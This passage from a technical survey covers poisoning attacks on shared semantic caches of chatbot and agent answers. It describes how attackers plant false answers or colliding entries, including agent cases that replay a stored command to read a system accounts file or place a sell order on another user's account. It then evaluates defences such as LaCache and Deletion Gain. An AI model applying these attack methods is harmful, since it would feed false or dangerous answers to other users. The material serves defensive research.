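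Information theory has an exact form of this. Let V be whether a hit is valid, X the full text of the stored question, the new question and the stored answer, and Z the pair of question embeddings. Write I(V; X) for the amount that X reveals about V. Then

I(V; Z) = I(V; X) − I(V; X | Z),

where the last term is what the text would still reveal about validity to someone who already had the embeddings. If that term is above zero, the embeddings reveal less than the text does.

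The earlier example of the tallest mountain in the Alps shows that the term can be above zero. The two questions are identical, so the pair of embeddings is the same whether the stored answer is the Matterhorn or Mont Blanc. Only checking the answer can reveal the mistake, so a better embedding model for questions would not help.

It is harder to say how much information about the questions the embeddings lose. Zhang, Yao and colleagues trained classifiers to predict whether a hit was valid, then tested them on fluently worded poisoned questions of a kind absent from the training data. They set each method to reject about 5% of valid hits. A classifier that received the two question embeddings blocked 61.5% of the poisoned hits, and adding an embedding of the stored answer raised this to 76.3%. Raising the cosine threshold blocked 24.0% of the same kind of attack. The embeddings therefore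 keep much of the useful information, which is lost only when the cache reduces them to a single similarity score.

A better classifier might find more of the information, so the remaining failures don't prove that it is gone. Two different texts usually get at least slightly different embeddings, which may preserve more than any current method can extract. But information that no fast method can use is of little use to an operator who needs a decision within milliseconds.

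Zhang, Yao and colleagues assume that the cache embeds everything the attacker wrote. If it embeds only the last message of a conversation, an attacker can put the harmful part in an earlier message, where it affects the stored answer without affecting the key at all. As with the missing image dimensions, a better comparison of keys can't detect the difference. The operator has to include all of the user's input in the key, or check the stored answer as well as comparing keys.

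## Attacks on shared caches of model answers

Most companies accept that a determined user can trick a chatbot into writing something false or harmful. Wu, Wang and colleagues explain that filters strict enough to prevent this would also block many honest requests, and that the damage normally stays within one user's session. With a shared cache, an attacker who has only an ordinary account can get a bad answer stored and sent to other users who later ask something similar.

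In early 2026 two teams each reported that such attacks succeeded about 80% to 90% of the time on test systems the researchers ran themselves.

### False answers to common questions

Wu, Wang and colleagues, from ByteDance and the Southern University of Science and Technology in China, studied attacks that target common questions rather than particular people. An attacker seldom knows what a particular person will ask, but can often guess what thousands of people will ask when a news story breaks. The team lists possible goals for an attacker, such as telling parents that aspirin is safe for children, sending shoppers to a phishing site, or making the chatbot refuse to help plan trips to the United States.

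Their experiments tested a milder harm. For each attempt, the researchers picked a random question from public collections of trivia, Wikipedia and web search questions, and put 1,000 other questions in the cache. They then tried to plant a short, plausible wrong answer, such as Lyon for the capital of France, and asked the original question. A language model judged whether the reply matched the planted answer, and the researchers agreed with 148 of the 150 verdicts they checked by hand. The results may not carry over to the worst harms on the team's list, because a model might refuse to write a phishing message more often than it refuses to make a small factual error.

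The team made 500 attempts in each case. On GPTCache, the planted answer reached the later user in 88% of attempts overall. Black-box attackers, who saw only the system's replies, succeeded 85% of the time, and knowing the embedding model and settings as well (white-box) raised this to 90%, a surprisingly small improvement. For black-box attacks on the commercial services, the only kind tested there, the team reports success rates of 82% for AWS, 89% for Azure and 87% for Alibaba, although its detailed AWS results average 81%. Success rates ranged from 76% to 98% depending on the product, the attacker's knowledge and which of three styles of request the team used.

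GPTCache can also store images. In a test of this feature, the attacker tried to make users who requested an image receive one with a Nike logo. Human evaluators judged that this worked in 81% of attempts.

The failed attempts were of four kinds:

- The bad request was not similar enough to the target question to reach the threshold.
- It reached the threshold, but another stored question was a closer match. A planted answer about a prehistoric flying reptile lost to a stored question about a bird named after the apostle Peter.
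- The model did not write the answer that the attacker wanted.
- The bad request itself hit an existing entry, so the system stored nothing new. One about the Earth's inner core matched a stored question about molten rock under the surface.

Web cache attackers also face the last problem. The number of stored questions had little effect on the attack's success, even when the team raised it to 5,000. The questions' similarity to the target mattered much more, and the attack succeeded less often as they became more similar to it.

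Victims do not have to use the attacker's wording. Wu, Wang and colleagues had a language model reword each of 20 target questions 20 times and counted how many rewordings received the planted answer from GPTCache. The share was 95.7% for black-box attacks and 70.0% for white-box attacks. The researchers attribute the difference to the white-box attacker's ability to fit the bad request very closely to one exact question, which makes it a poorer match for other wordings. An attacker who knows more about the cache may therefore reach fewer people. The 95.7% is also higher than the 85% success rate of black-box attacks on the original questions, so this test presumably started with entries already in the cache.

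### Unrelated requests that collide

Zhang, Liu and colleagues tested the weakness they predicted from their comparison with fuzzy hashes. In their attack, the attacker's request can be on a quite different topic from the victim's question, as long as the two embeddings are close enough.

They used 50 harmless questions from Natural Questions, a public collection of Google searches. They took the bad requests from a set of 4,185 they had generated with GPT-5.2, on themes such as revealing account details, giving unauthorised financial instructions and giving harmful health advice. The team tried a slower version of the attack, which sends more requests to the target system, and a faster one, which they consider more practical. The table gives their hit rates beside the success rates from Wu, Wang and colleagues.

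| System | Wu, Wang and colleagues: planted answer received | Zhang, Liu and colleagues: planted entry hit, slower version | Faster version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPTCache, text | 88% | 86.9% | 83.1% |
| GPTCache, images | 81% | – | – |
| Semantic KV cache | – | 85.8% | 80.4% |
| AWS | 82% | 80.6% | 78.2% |
| Azure | 89% | 88.3% | 86.7% |
| Alibaba | 87% | – | – |

The columns look alike but measure different things. Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LaCache*, rebuilt both attacks to test a defence, and they separate the two steps that an attack has to complete:

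success rate = Pr(the model writes the bad answer) × Pr(a later request hits it, given that it did).

Wu, Wang and colleagues measured the whole product. A hit rate alone does not show whether the model refused the bad request, in which case the victim receives a harmless refusal. For GPTCache, Zhang, Liu and colleagues also found the harmful behaviour in 81.1% of replies with the slower version and 77.1% with the faster one. About 93% of hits therefore produced the behaviour the attacker wanted. Zhang, Liu and colleagues give only hit rates for AWS and Azure, so the rate of harmful replies there was probably somewhat lower than the hit rates in the table.

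The sample was also small. With 50 questions, chance alone could shift a rate of 85% by about ten percentage points in either direction, so the differences between products in this study mean little. The hit rate also depended little on the language model behind the cache. When the researchers swapped in four other models, the faster version's hit rate on GPTCache stayed between 81.0% and 84.6%, as expected when the embedding model alone decides what matches.

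An attacker who doesn't know which embedding model a service uses can prepare the attack using a different one. Zhang, Liu and colleagues tested every pairing of four popular small models. When the attacker and the target used the same model, 92.1% to 94.0% of questions hit the planted entry. When they used different models, 49.8% to 86.9% did. The four models formed two pairs whose members worked well as substitutes for each other, with rates of 79% or more within a pair and 50% to 60% between models from different pairs.

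This makes the main GPTCache result less general than it looks. In that test, the target used the E5 model and the attacker used BGE, the best substitute for it. With the other two models, the rates against E5 were 54% and 58%. A black-box attacker who chose a poor substitute would therefore do much worse than the headline figure, though still well enough to cause harm. However, neither AWS nor Azure publishes the details of the model the researchers attacked, so the high hit rates on both suggest that guessing wrong is not always a serious obstacle.

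However, not every method produces such collisions easily. A general-purpose search technique that the team used for comparison reached only 36.2% on GPTCache, 12.4% on AWS and 15.2% on Azure.

### Agents that act on stored answers

An unrelated answer can do more damage in an AI agent than in a chatbot. A person who asks a chatbot about history and receives payment instructions will probably notice that something is wrong, but an agent may carry out the instructions without detecting the error.

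Zhang, Liu and colleagues tested this with tasks from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a benchmark that tests whether a model chooses the right software tool for a request. Their cache stored each tool call with its result and returned both on a hit. The planted entry contained a command to read a system file that lists user accounts. In the test with a semantic cache, 90.6% of requests hit the planted entry.

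Without an attack, the agent chose the right tool in 93.2% of cases and gave the right answer in 87.0%. For the attack, the paper reports 8.7% and 3.2%, which it defines as the share of cases in which the agent used the attacker's tool or returned the attacker's result. These figures are too low for that definition, because nine out of ten requests hit the attacker's entry, but they fit as the share of cases that the agent still got right. The 9.4% of requests that missed the planted entry would go to the model as usual. If it chose the right tool for 93.2% of them, it would be right in 8.8% of all cases, close to the reported 8.7%. On this reading, correct answers fell from 87.0% to 3.2%. That is lower than the roughly 8% that the same calculation gives for correct answers, and the paper does not explain the gap. With a semantic KV cache, correct answers fell to 7.9%.

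The team also built a simulated trading agent that could buy and sell shares for its users. In the normal run, a user asked for investment advice based on recent news, and the agent replied cautiously and made no trade. In the attacked run, the attacker got the agent to write a response that included an order to sell 5,000 shares of "Stock A", and GPTCache stored that response. Another user then asked a harmless question about market news. The question matched the planted response, and the system placed the sell order on that user's account.

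This is a single demonstration with no success rate, and it depends on an unwise design. An order to sell shares makes sense only for the account it was written for. A cache that reuses such orders could sell one customer's shares because of another customer's genuine request, even without an attacker. A broker that asked users to confirm each trade, or that never cached responses containing orders, would avoid this problem. The case still shows how much the harm depends on what the system does after a cache hit. In the benchmark test, the system returned an old result without running the tool again, but in the trading test it carried out the stored order.

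### How the two attacks differ

Wu, Wang and colleagues word the bad request similarly to the target question, so the two embeddings are already close. The main difficulty is making the model give a false answer to a question it could answer correctly. The reply is easier to believe because it is on the right subject. Zhang, Liu and colleagues start from a request on another subject, so the main difficulty is making the keys match. However, the attacker can plant a much wider range of content, including commands unrelated to the victim's question.

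The difference is not absolute. In their white-box tests, Wu, Wang and colleagues also added text for its effect on the embedding.

Wu, Wang and colleagues describe their paper as the first to show that semantic caches are vulnerable to poisoning, and Zhang, Liu and colleagues describe theirs as the first systematic study of how cache collisions can corrupt what users receive. Zhang, Liu and colleagues put their paper online on 30 January 2026, about three weeks before Wu, Wang and colleagues presented theirs at the NDSS security conference. But conferences choose their papers months ahead, and Wu, Wang and colleagues cite a web page they consulted in April 2025, so their project was probably well under way by then.

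The claims are also narrower than they first appear, and both can be true. Wu, Wang and colleagues showed that one user could plant an answer for others, while Zhang, Liu and colleagues explained the problem as a conflict between useful matching and resistance to collisions. Zhang, Liu and colleagues call the NDSS paper by Wu, Wang and colleagues "concurrent", which seems fair. They also use that word for another NDSS paper, by Wu, Ying and colleagues, that also included an attack on GPTCache.

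### Victims who choose their own words

Wu, Ying and colleagues ran a more realistic test, because the attacker had to guess how customers would phrase their requests. They simulated a customer-service chatbot and tried to steer people who wanted to cancel a subscription towards a competitor called Fantastic Music. The victims' messages were 100 cancellation requests from a customer-support dataset.

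On average, 66% of these requests hit a poisoned entry. The highest rate was 72%, which took more than 500 planted entries, at about 75 cents per 500. (The paper's introduction gives the rate as 75%.) These rates are well below the 95.7% that Wu, Wang and colleagues found for rewordings, probably in part because a language model had produced those rewordings from the exact target question. Even 66% may be too high, since the cache in this test apparently held only poisoned entries, with no genuine ones that the requests could have matched instead.

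In a variation, the chatbot looked up three similar past conversations and added them to each question before computing the key. The attacker then needed only 100 planted entries to do about as well. The chatbot found much the same conversations for different customers' questions, which raised the average similarity between their keys from about 0.77 to 0.83. The looser threshold in this test, 0.6 instead of 0.8, must also have helped the attacker. But the added conversations sometimes led the model to correct the bad answer while writing it, so the share of hits that delivered a poisoned reply fell to 92%.

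Later work suggests that success rates can be much lower. Zhang, Yao and colleagues, some of whom also worked on the collision attack, compared three classes of attack. In the hardest class, only 30.0% of attempts succeeded from start to finish, even with no defence in place. This doesn't contradict the earlier results, because the attacks and test conditions differ. But it does show that a rate of 80% to 90% applies to particular attacks on particular systems and is a poor estimate for semantic caches in general.

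### How closely the tests resemble real services

Both teams refer in their AWS tests to a design that AWS published for customers to build from its products, so another customer's version may have different settings. The Azure results may concern different products, since Zhang, Liu and colleagues tested API Management, while Wu, Wang and colleagues cite Microsoft's guide to caching with its Cosmos DB database. Alibaba specified no default threshold, so Wu, Wang and colleagues chose 0.8.

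The choice of questions probably favoured the attacker. A random trivia question seldom closely resembles any of 1,000 others. A question that thousands of people ask is a more attractive target, but the cache is also more likely to contain a genuine answer to it already. Wu, Ying and colleagues list this among the attacker's main practical problems. They also assume that the attacker can send unlimited requests, and note that rate limits, login requirements and bot checks would make attacks harder. Wu, Wang and colleagues reply that an attacker can spread requests over several accounts.

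Planted entries also disappear. Wu, Wang and colleagues concede that a busy cache may replace them quickly, but argue that even occasional hits can mislead many people over time. A rough calculation shows when this is likely. Suppose a cache holds N entries and removes the oldest first. A share m of requests misses and adds a new entry, and a share p of requests would hit the bad one. The bad entry then lasts for about N/m requests and reaches about

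pN / m

users. With 1,000 entries, half of all requests missing and one request in a thousand matching, that is two people. The number of requests per second does not matter here, because a busier service removes the entry sooner but also handles more requests in the meantime.

Traffic does matter if entries expire after a fixed time. With r requests per second and a limit of T seconds, an entry reaches about prT users, where p is the fraction of requests that match it. Wu, Wang and colleagues typically simulated 500 users, who together sent about two requests per second. If one request in a thousand matched, an entry that lasted 10 seconds would reach 0.02 of these users on average, so an attacker would need about 50 such entries to mislead one person. On a service with 1,000 requests per second, each entry would reach ten users.

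Wu, Wang and colleagues report that Alibaba's cache entries last 10 seconds by default, and they used the same lifetime in their AWS and Azure tests. That figure may not be typical even of Alibaba. Higress' *AI 缓存* ("AI Cache"), which documents the caching feature of Alibaba's AI gateway, gives 10 seconds as the time the gateway waits for a reply from the cache's storage. It gives the default lifetime of an entry as 0, meaning that the entry never expires. The English version, Higress' *AI Cache*, and Alibaba Cloud's own page, *AI 缓存*, give the same default lifetime. Unless Alibaba has changed the setting, the researchers seem to have confused the two values. Entries that never expire would make the attack easier to sustain than it was in their tests, because an operator who kept the default could go on serving a poisoned answer until someone noticed it or the storage removed it for another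 reason.

Other products set limits between these extremes. Kong's *AI Semantic Cache* keeps entries for five minutes by default. vLLM Semantic Router, which directs requests to different models, keeps them for an hour and holds at most 1,000. Alibaba Cloud's *Cache*, the guide to the company's managed gateway, lists a default lifetime of 30 minutes for exact matching but no lifetime for semantic matching.

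Wu, Wang and colleagues reported their findings to the companies before publishing. Alibaba confirmed the risk and promised to add a clear warning to the Higress documentation. *Semantic Caching*, a Higress set-up guide, had no such warning in June 2026, and the Chinese page for the caching feature still had none in July. AWS and Microsoft acknowledged the report and were still investigating when the paper appeared. GPTCache's developers accepted a patch from Wu, Ying and colleagues that lets operators have a language model check stored answers before users receive them. Zhang, Liu and colleagues wrote that they were coordinating with the developers concerned.

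No attack of this kind on users of a real service appears to have become public. Promptfoo, which makes tools for testing AI systems, lists the collision attack in its vulnerability database, but relies entirely on the paper by Zhang, Liu and colleagues and notes that nobody has independently verified the findings. The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that none have happened, because a victim would see what looked like an ordinary answer and, if it was wrong, would most likely blame the model.

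## Checking a stored answer before serving it

An operator who shares a cache between users can't rely on victims to report bad entries, so the operator has to check entries automatically. The check has to be fast, because a slow one would use up the time that caching saves.

Some false alarms are acceptable in a check. When it rejects a good entry, the system calls the model as it would on a miss, and the operator pays for one extra answer. Accepting a poisoned entry is worse because a user receives the attacker's answer. Researchers therefore often let a check reject a fixed share of good hits, usually 5%, and measure how many poisoned entries it blocks at that setting.

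Zhang, Yao and colleagues compared many defences in this way on about 2,400 poisoned entries of three classes. The first class was collision attacks like those Zhang, Liu and colleagues devised, and the second was false-answer attacks modelled on those of Wu, Wang and colleagues. Zhang, Yao and colleagues created the third, harder class themselves, using fluent questions about as long as legitimate ones.

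### Filters that read a single request

Wu, Wang and colleagues first tried three existing defences against malicious prompts: a perplexity filter, paraphrasing and classifiers.

Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model. For a text of n tokens, w₁ to wₙ, it is

PPL = exp(−(1/n) Σ log P(wₜ | w₁ … wₜ₋₁)),

where P is the probability that the model gives to each token after reading the ones before it. If every token had a probability of one in ten, the perplexity would be 10. Ordinary sentences score low and random strings of words score high, so a filter can reject any request above a threshold.

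The paraphrasing defence has a model reword each request before the system uses it, in the hope that the new wording no longer matches the attacker's target. The classifier defence uses three small models trained to recognise prompt injection, which is text written to make a model ignore its proper task. It flags a request when at least two of the three detect an injection.

The team scored each defence by its precision, the share of flagged requests that are malicious, and its recall, the share of malicious requests that it flags. The F1 score combines them:

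F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The F1 score runs from 0 to 1 and is low if either precision or recall is low. Against black-box attacks, the average F1 was 0.37 for perplexity, 0.53 for paraphrasing and 0.50 for the classifiers.

The perplexity filter flagged every malicious request, but its average precision was 0.22, so almost four in five of the requests it flagged were harmless. Flagging every request would also catch every attack, but would amount to switching the cache off. Paraphrasing and the classifiers raised no false alarms but missed many attacks. Each caught 95% of the requests that used open prompt injection. On the plainest style of request, paraphrasing caught 6% and the classifiers 34%.

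Filters that read only the first request fail because that request may contain nothing wrong. A request that makes the model describe Mount Fuji looks harmless, and so does the description. The harm arises only when the cache sends that description to someone who asked for the highest mountain in the world, and the filter has no access to that person's question. Filters for harmful content also often miss false facts. In the test by Zhang, Yao and colleagues, one such filter blocked every collision attack, because those contained conspicuous instructions, but only 45% of the false-answer attacks and 30% of the hardest class.

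Zhang, Liu and colleagues suggest running the perplexity filter when the system stores an entry. A small model such as GPT-2 scores the question once, and the system keeps unusual questions out of the shared cache. This adds no time to later hits, and a user who asks an honest but unusual question still gets an answer, though the system doesn't reuse it. The team compared the perplexity of stored questions with that of ordinary ones but gave no detection rate. Liang, Wang and colleagues later tested a perplexity filter set to keep 95% of honest hits. It lowered the hit rate of collision attacks from 80% to 65%, and that of three styles of false-answer attack by at most four percentage points.

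### Comparing the new question with the stored answer

The defence that Wu, Wang and colleagues propose waits until a new question hits an entry. It then computes the perplexity of the stored answer y given the new question q:

PPL(y | q) = exp(−(1/n) Σ log P(yₜ | q, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)).

A text about Mount Fuji is an unlikely answer to a question about the world's highest mountain, so its perplexity is high and the system rejects the cache hit. On 100 randomly chosen questions, the F1 score ranged from 0.80 to 0.92, depending on the attack style and the attacker's knowledge. The reported headline figure is 0.87.

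The team warns that many of its test questions were factual, and that the check is weaker on opinions and open-ended questions. The check measures whether an answer is a plausible reply, and advertising or slander can be plausible. For example, if someone asks for the best virtual-reality headset, an answer that promotes an obscure brand reads as naturally as any other.

Later tests gave worse results on factual questions too. With false alarms held to 5%, Zhang, Yao and colleagues found that the same kind of check blocked 41% to 55% of poisoned entries, depending on the class. It blocked 1.5% of entries from one style of false-answer attack, whose wrong answers read fluently. Liang, Wang and colleagues found that 41% to 72% of successfully planted entries still reached their targets.

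Part of the gap may come from how each team set its threshold. Wu, Wang and colleagues chose theirs from the measured results, which can make a method look better than it is. Xin and Abouelseoud show the size of this effect with a different kind of check. On search queries, that check's largest lead over a plain similarity threshold was 4.50 percentage points when they picked the best setting afterwards, and 2.33 when they set the threshold on earlier data.

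#### Language models as judges

A large language model can check the texts more intelligently, but it takes longer. Zhang, Yao and colleagues gave one the stored and new questions and asked it ten times whether reuse was safe. It blocked every collision attack and about 70% of each of the other two classes, but took 4.4 seconds per cache hit, about as long as an answer without a cache took in AWS's test. A smaller model on the team's own hardware took 47 milliseconds but blocked only 24% of the false-answer attacks and 41% of the hardest class.

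In this test, the judge unexpectedly did worse when it could also read the stored answer. The larger judge rejected 30% of honest entries from one dataset in all ten votes, so no setting could keep its false alarms to 5%. A second version of its instructions failed in the same way. Operators who turn on GPTCache's optional model check would therefore benefit from measuring how many good answers it rejects.

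Judges may do better on ordinary mistakes. *Asynchronous Verified Semantic Caching for Tiered LLM Architectures* (Singh, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes Krites, an Apple design for services that store answers vetted in advance. When a question falls just short of matching a vetted answer, the user gets the usual reply without waiting. A judge then decides in the background whether later users who ask the same thing can get the vetted answer. Claude Opus 4.5's judgments matched those of human reviewers on 99 of 100 borderline pairs, though with a sample that small, the true agreement rate could be several points lower.

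However, Krites would do little against poisoning, because its judge checks only the vetted answers, which an attacker cannot write. The system still serves answers from a second store, which the model generated for users, on similarity alone.

Xin and Abouelseoud instead use a small model to score how well the stored answer fits the new question on each borderline hit. Each check took about 33 milliseconds. At the same error rate, a perfect checker would have let the cache serve 21 to 28 percentage points more requests than a similarity threshold did. The actual off-the-shelf model gained 0.9 to 3.1 points on chatbot questions. On search queries, it did worse than the threshold in five of six settings and tied in the other.

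Training the model on labelled examples from the same traffic improved it enough to beat the threshold in all 18 settings across three datasets, by up to 6.9 points. In practice, an operator would have to collect the labels from audits or user feedback. The method tolerated about 30% wrong labels, but beyond that, training made the model worse.

These results concern ordinary traffic, and attackers can exploit a design that checks only borderline hits. Xin and Abouelseoud's system serves any match above 0.97 without a check, but a poisoned question can score higher than that with some embedding models. Liang, Wang and colleagues also tried checking fewer hits in their own defence, but it protected users as well as checking every hit only when it checked nearly all attack hits.

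### Generating the start of a fresh answer

That defence is LaCache, which they published in August 2026. It starts from the fact that an attacker can word a request freely but has no control over how the model would answer the victim's question. LaCache works in four steps:

1. When the system stores an answer, it also records the first 20 tokens.
2. When a new question hits the entry, the model begins a fresh answer to it and stops after 20 tokens.
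3. The system computes the cosine similarity of the two openings.
4. If the similarity reaches a second threshold, 0.70 in the main test, the user gets the stored answer. Otherwise the model writes the fresh one in full.

Liang, Wang and colleagues prove a guarantee for this design under two assumptions. One is that the poisoned answer differs in meaning from the genuine answer by more than a set distance. The other is that the openings preserve enough of that difference. Let p₂ be the highest probability that the comparison treats two texts that far apart as a match. LaCache then detects the attack with a probability of at least

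1 − p₂.

In a test with 500 pairs of unrelated questions, p₂ came out at zero.

The proof is short and relies mainly on its assumptions. If two openings are far apart, a comparison that seldom confuses distant texts will nearly always detect the difference. The guarantee therefore depends on the assumption that real poisoned answers are far from genuine ones. The team tested this on one style of attack and found that it held for more than 95% of the pairs.

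LaCache blocked most of the attacks in the team's own experiments. With the main pair of models, the share of successfully planted collision attacks that reached the victim fell from 80% to zero. For three styles of false-answer attack, it fell from 91–97% to 1–14%. LaCache also reduced the share of honest paraphrases that hit the cache, from 100% to 93%. With other models this share was as low as 85%, compared with 95% without LaCache.

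Each check took 108.5 milliseconds on two high-end graphics processors, or 68.6 with a built-in helper that drafts tokens for the main model to verify. The team estimates that an operator would keep 73% to 97% of the computing savings from an ordinary cache. Savings are smallest for short answers, because the 20 tokens used in the check are a large part of the work. If every answer were 32 tokens long, at least 23.5% of requests would have to hit the cache for it to save as much computing as it uses.

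The team also simulated attackers who knew about LaCache and tried to get around it. The most successful type of attack worked in 17% of attempts. The researchers read all 34 poisoned replies from those successful attempts and judged that none was a convincing replacement for the genuine answer. They acknowledge that their guarantee does not cover this type of attack.

#### False answers that resemble true ones

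A more serious objection, from Zhang, Yao and colleagues, is that a wrong answer can pass if its wording is close to that of the right one. Liang, Wang and colleagues report figures in the LaCache paper that support this. When they compared "The capital of Australia is Sydney" with the opening of a genuine answer, the similarity was 0.824. A statement that water boils at 80 degrees Celsius at sea level scored 0.827. Correct stored answers to the same questions scored higher, at 0.969 and 0.952, but all four scores are above the 0.70 threshold of LaCache's main setting, so it would apparently serve both false answers. A threshold high enough to stop them would also reject many good answers, because honest pairs averaged only 0.87.

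In the three-class test, LaCache blocked every collision attack, but only 37% of the false-answer attacks and 39% of the hardest class. The 39% figure understates its value because many entries in that class had failed to make the model give a false answer, and LaCache was right to accept those. Attack success, measured by the poisoned answers that users would have received, fell from 30.0% to 5.6% in the hardest class, but only from 80.2% to 44.9% for false-answer attacks.

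Liang, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee does not cover subtle misinformation, but argue that such attacks are harder to carry out and of little use to an attacker. The 80.2% success rate without a defence suggests that they are not very hard. A single wrong number can also make advice about a medicine dangerous.

### Deleting parts of the stored question

In September 2026, Zhang, Yao and colleagues proposed a check that looks for the attacker's added text. In the attacks they studied, a poisoned question combines a version of the target question, which causes the cache hits, with extra text that produces the bad answer. The extra text slightly weakens the match with the victim's question, so deleting it should improve the match, whereas deleting part of a legitimate question usually removes some of its meaning and makes the match worse.

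Let k be the stored question, q the new one, E the embedding model and D(k) a set of shortened versions of k. The Deletion Gain is

DG(k, q) = max cos(E(s), E(q)) − cos(E(k), E(q)),

where the maximum is over every shortened version s in D(k).

Suppose a poisoned question has a similarity of 0.86 with a user's question, and its highest-scoring shortened version has a similarity of 0.95. The gain is 0.95 − 0.86 = +0.09. A plain paraphrase that scores 0.93 in full and at most 0.90 after a deletion has a gain of −0.03. The check flags an entry when its gain exceeds a threshold that the operator sets from legitimate traffic.

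Real differences in similarity are often much smaller. In one of the team's examples, a poisoned question about when a man called Samuel Blackwell died also contained a wrong year. Deleting the year raised the similarity from 0.974 to 0.996, a gain of 0.022, which exceeded the threshold of about 0.003. For an unpoisoned question about the name of John Adams's wife, every deletion lowered the similarity.

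The system doesn't know which words the attacker added, so when it stores a question, it divides the text into four roughly equal parts, and separately into two-word pieces. It then computes an embedding for every unbroken run of pieces shorter than the whole question. A split into m pieces has m(m + 1)/2 − 1 such runs, so the four-part split has nine. On a hit, the system only has to compare embeddings it has already computed.

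The search doesn't need to find the exact boundary. Let r be the attacker's version of the target question without the added text. The team proves that if the embedding of some shortened version is within a distance ε of r's (with both scaled to length 1), then

DG(k, q) ≥ cos(E(r), E(q)) − cos(E(k), E(q)) − ε.

If r itself would score 0.95 in the example above, and a shortened version lies within 0.02 of it, the gain is at least 0.07. The proof assumes that such a version exists, and it is useful only if removing the added text improves the match. Where the researchers knew exactly what the attacker had added, they could test whether removing it improved the match, and it did for 98.7% of the false-answer attacks and 88.0% of one group in the hardest class.

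#### The Answer Check

Polite phrases also produce a gain. One honest user's stored question began with "Please tell me" and asked for the longest word in the English dictionary. Deleting the opening raised the similarity by 0.048, more than deleting the wrong year did in the poisoned example. The Answer Check separates the two cases by testing whether the deleted text influenced the stored answer. It uses two measures:

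ADL = cos(E(k), E(y)) − cos(E(s\*), E(y))

Echo = the number of words that appear in both the deleted text and the stored answer but not in the new question.

Here y is the stored answer and s\* is the shortened version with the highest similarity to q. ADL, the answer deletion loss, is high when the full question resembles the answer more than the shortened version does. Echo leaves out common words such as "the". The system rejects a hit if the Deletion Gain is above its threshold and either ADL is above its own threshold or Echo is at least 1.

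In the Blackwell example, the wrong year appears in both the deleted text and the stored answer, so Echo is 1 and the system rejects the hit. None of "Please tell me" appears in the stored answer about the longest word, so the system serves that answer. On honest questions with added courtesies or similar instructions, the system rejected between 48% and 94% of good hits when it used Deletion Gain alone, and between 6% and 13% when it also used the Answer Check.

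#### Results and assumptions

At a 5% false-positive rate, the combined check blocked 98.2% of the collision attacks, 95.6% of the false-answer attacks and 82.0% of the hardest class. The share of attacks that would have delivered a poisoned answer fell to 1.4%, 2.6% and 0.6%, respectively. The check added 0.02 to 0.11 milliseconds to each cache hit. The shortened versions take up 11 to 104 kilobytes per entry. That is trivial for GPTCache's default of 1,000 entries, but a million entries could take up about 100 gigabytes.

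The block rate depends on the embedding model and the data. On the hardest class, it ranged from 70.5% to 82.0% across four models. On questions from another source, it was 65%, compared with 51% for raising the similarity threshold. An operator who could accept only 1% false positives would block 58% of the hardest class.

The researchers also tried five kinds of attack designed to defeat the check. With the defence in place, success rates ranged from zero to 8.7%. An attacker who knew the exact wording of the victim's question had the highest rate, down from 58.7% without the defence. In the test where the check blocked the fewest of the attackers' entries, it accepted 1,360, but only 17 of those contained the false answer. The attackers' efforts to avoid detection had mostly stopped the model from giving the answer they wanted. This result depends on the models tested, and a more compliant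 model might give the attacker better results.

The method assumes that each request is a single message and that the cache key includes everything the attacker wrote, which isn't true of caches that embed only the last message of a conversation. It also assumes that the model answers every rewording of the target question correctly unless the attacker adds something. If the model already gets one wording wrong, an attacker can store the wrong answer without adding any text, so there is nothing to delete. The team excludes such attacks because they can spread only errors that the model already makes.

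For the same reason, the check is poor at catching accidental invalid hits. On the chatbot prompts where only 15.8% of hits were valid, it rejected 30.6% of all hits. Excluding the valid hits it rejected, it removed about 35% of the invalid ones. The same calculation for search queries gives about 3%. To reduce ordinary mistakes as well, an operator would need a second check, such as the trained model that Xin and Abouelseoud tested.

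### How the methods compare

Scores from different papers are not directly comparable. Wu, Wang and colleagues report F1 on their own sample; Liang, Wang and colleagues count hits only among attacks that had already produced the bad answer; and Zhang, Yao and colleagues count every poisoned entry, including those whose stored answer was harmless. Scores also depend on what the attacks contain. LaCache's own tests included refusals, advertisements and malicious links, which differ more from a genuine answer than a wrong name or date does. The three-class test compares the methods on the same entries, but its designers also built the winning method and created the hardest class themselves.

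The times in this table come from different machines, so only the large differences mean much.

| Method | Information used | Added time per hit | Main gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Perplexity filter at storage | Stored question | None | Fluent requests pass |
| Query-answer perplexity | New question and stored answer | About 10 ms | Plausible falsehoods and opinions pass |
| Language model as judge | Both questions, sometimes the stored answer | 47 ms to 4.4 s | Slow, or wrong too often |
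| Small trained model | New question and stored answer | About 33 ms | Needs labelled examples from the same traffic |
| LaCache | Openings of the stored answer and a fresh one | 50 to 109 ms | False answers worded like true ones pass |
| Deletion Gain with Answer Check | Parts of the stored question, new question and stored answer | 0.02 to 0.11 ms | Misses attacker's text outside the key and the model's own errors |

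Combining checks helps only if they fail on different attacks. Liang, Wang and colleagues extended LaCache with two filters on the wording of requests. The filters stopped no additional attacks, and the share of honest paraphrases that hit the cache fell from 93% to 87%. LaCache and Deletion Gain look like a better pair, because LaCache checks the answer's content and Deletion Gain checks how the attacker obtained it. None of these checks can read an adapter, and an operator who keeps each user's cache separate has much less need for them.

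## Shared retrieved context and agent memory

A model that reads retrieved context before answering may catch a bad item, but that item can affect a much wider range of requests than a bad stored answer.

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the system fetches the few documents whose embeddings are closest to the question's embedding and adds them to the prompt. Agent memory works similarly, except that the agent writes many of the items itself. After finishing a task, it may save the request and the steps it took, then fetch that record as a worked example when a similar request arrives. Some agents also turn their records into skills, which are reusable procedures that often include code.

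Many of these systems fetch a fixed number of items, often three to five, even when none match the request well. A bad record therefore only has to rank high enough to be among them. But the model sees several items at once, so good ones may outweigh a bad one.

A procedure can cause harm on requests it was not written for, because the agent copies the method rather than the answer. If the record of a data-cleaning job omits a safety check, the agent may skip that check when cleaning different data for another person, and the resulting report would look normal.

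### Why designers pool memory

An agent that keeps a separate memory for each user can't use what it learned from one user to help another. Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Others, Acting for You*, describe a company whose employees each have their own copy of an agent. A procedure for a common coding task could help all of them, but one employee's preferred way of naming variables could not. The team's system, ShareMem, puts procedures in a common pool and keeps preferences in each user's memory. Before a procedure enters the pool, a language model replaces any personal details with a reminder to look up the current user's preference.

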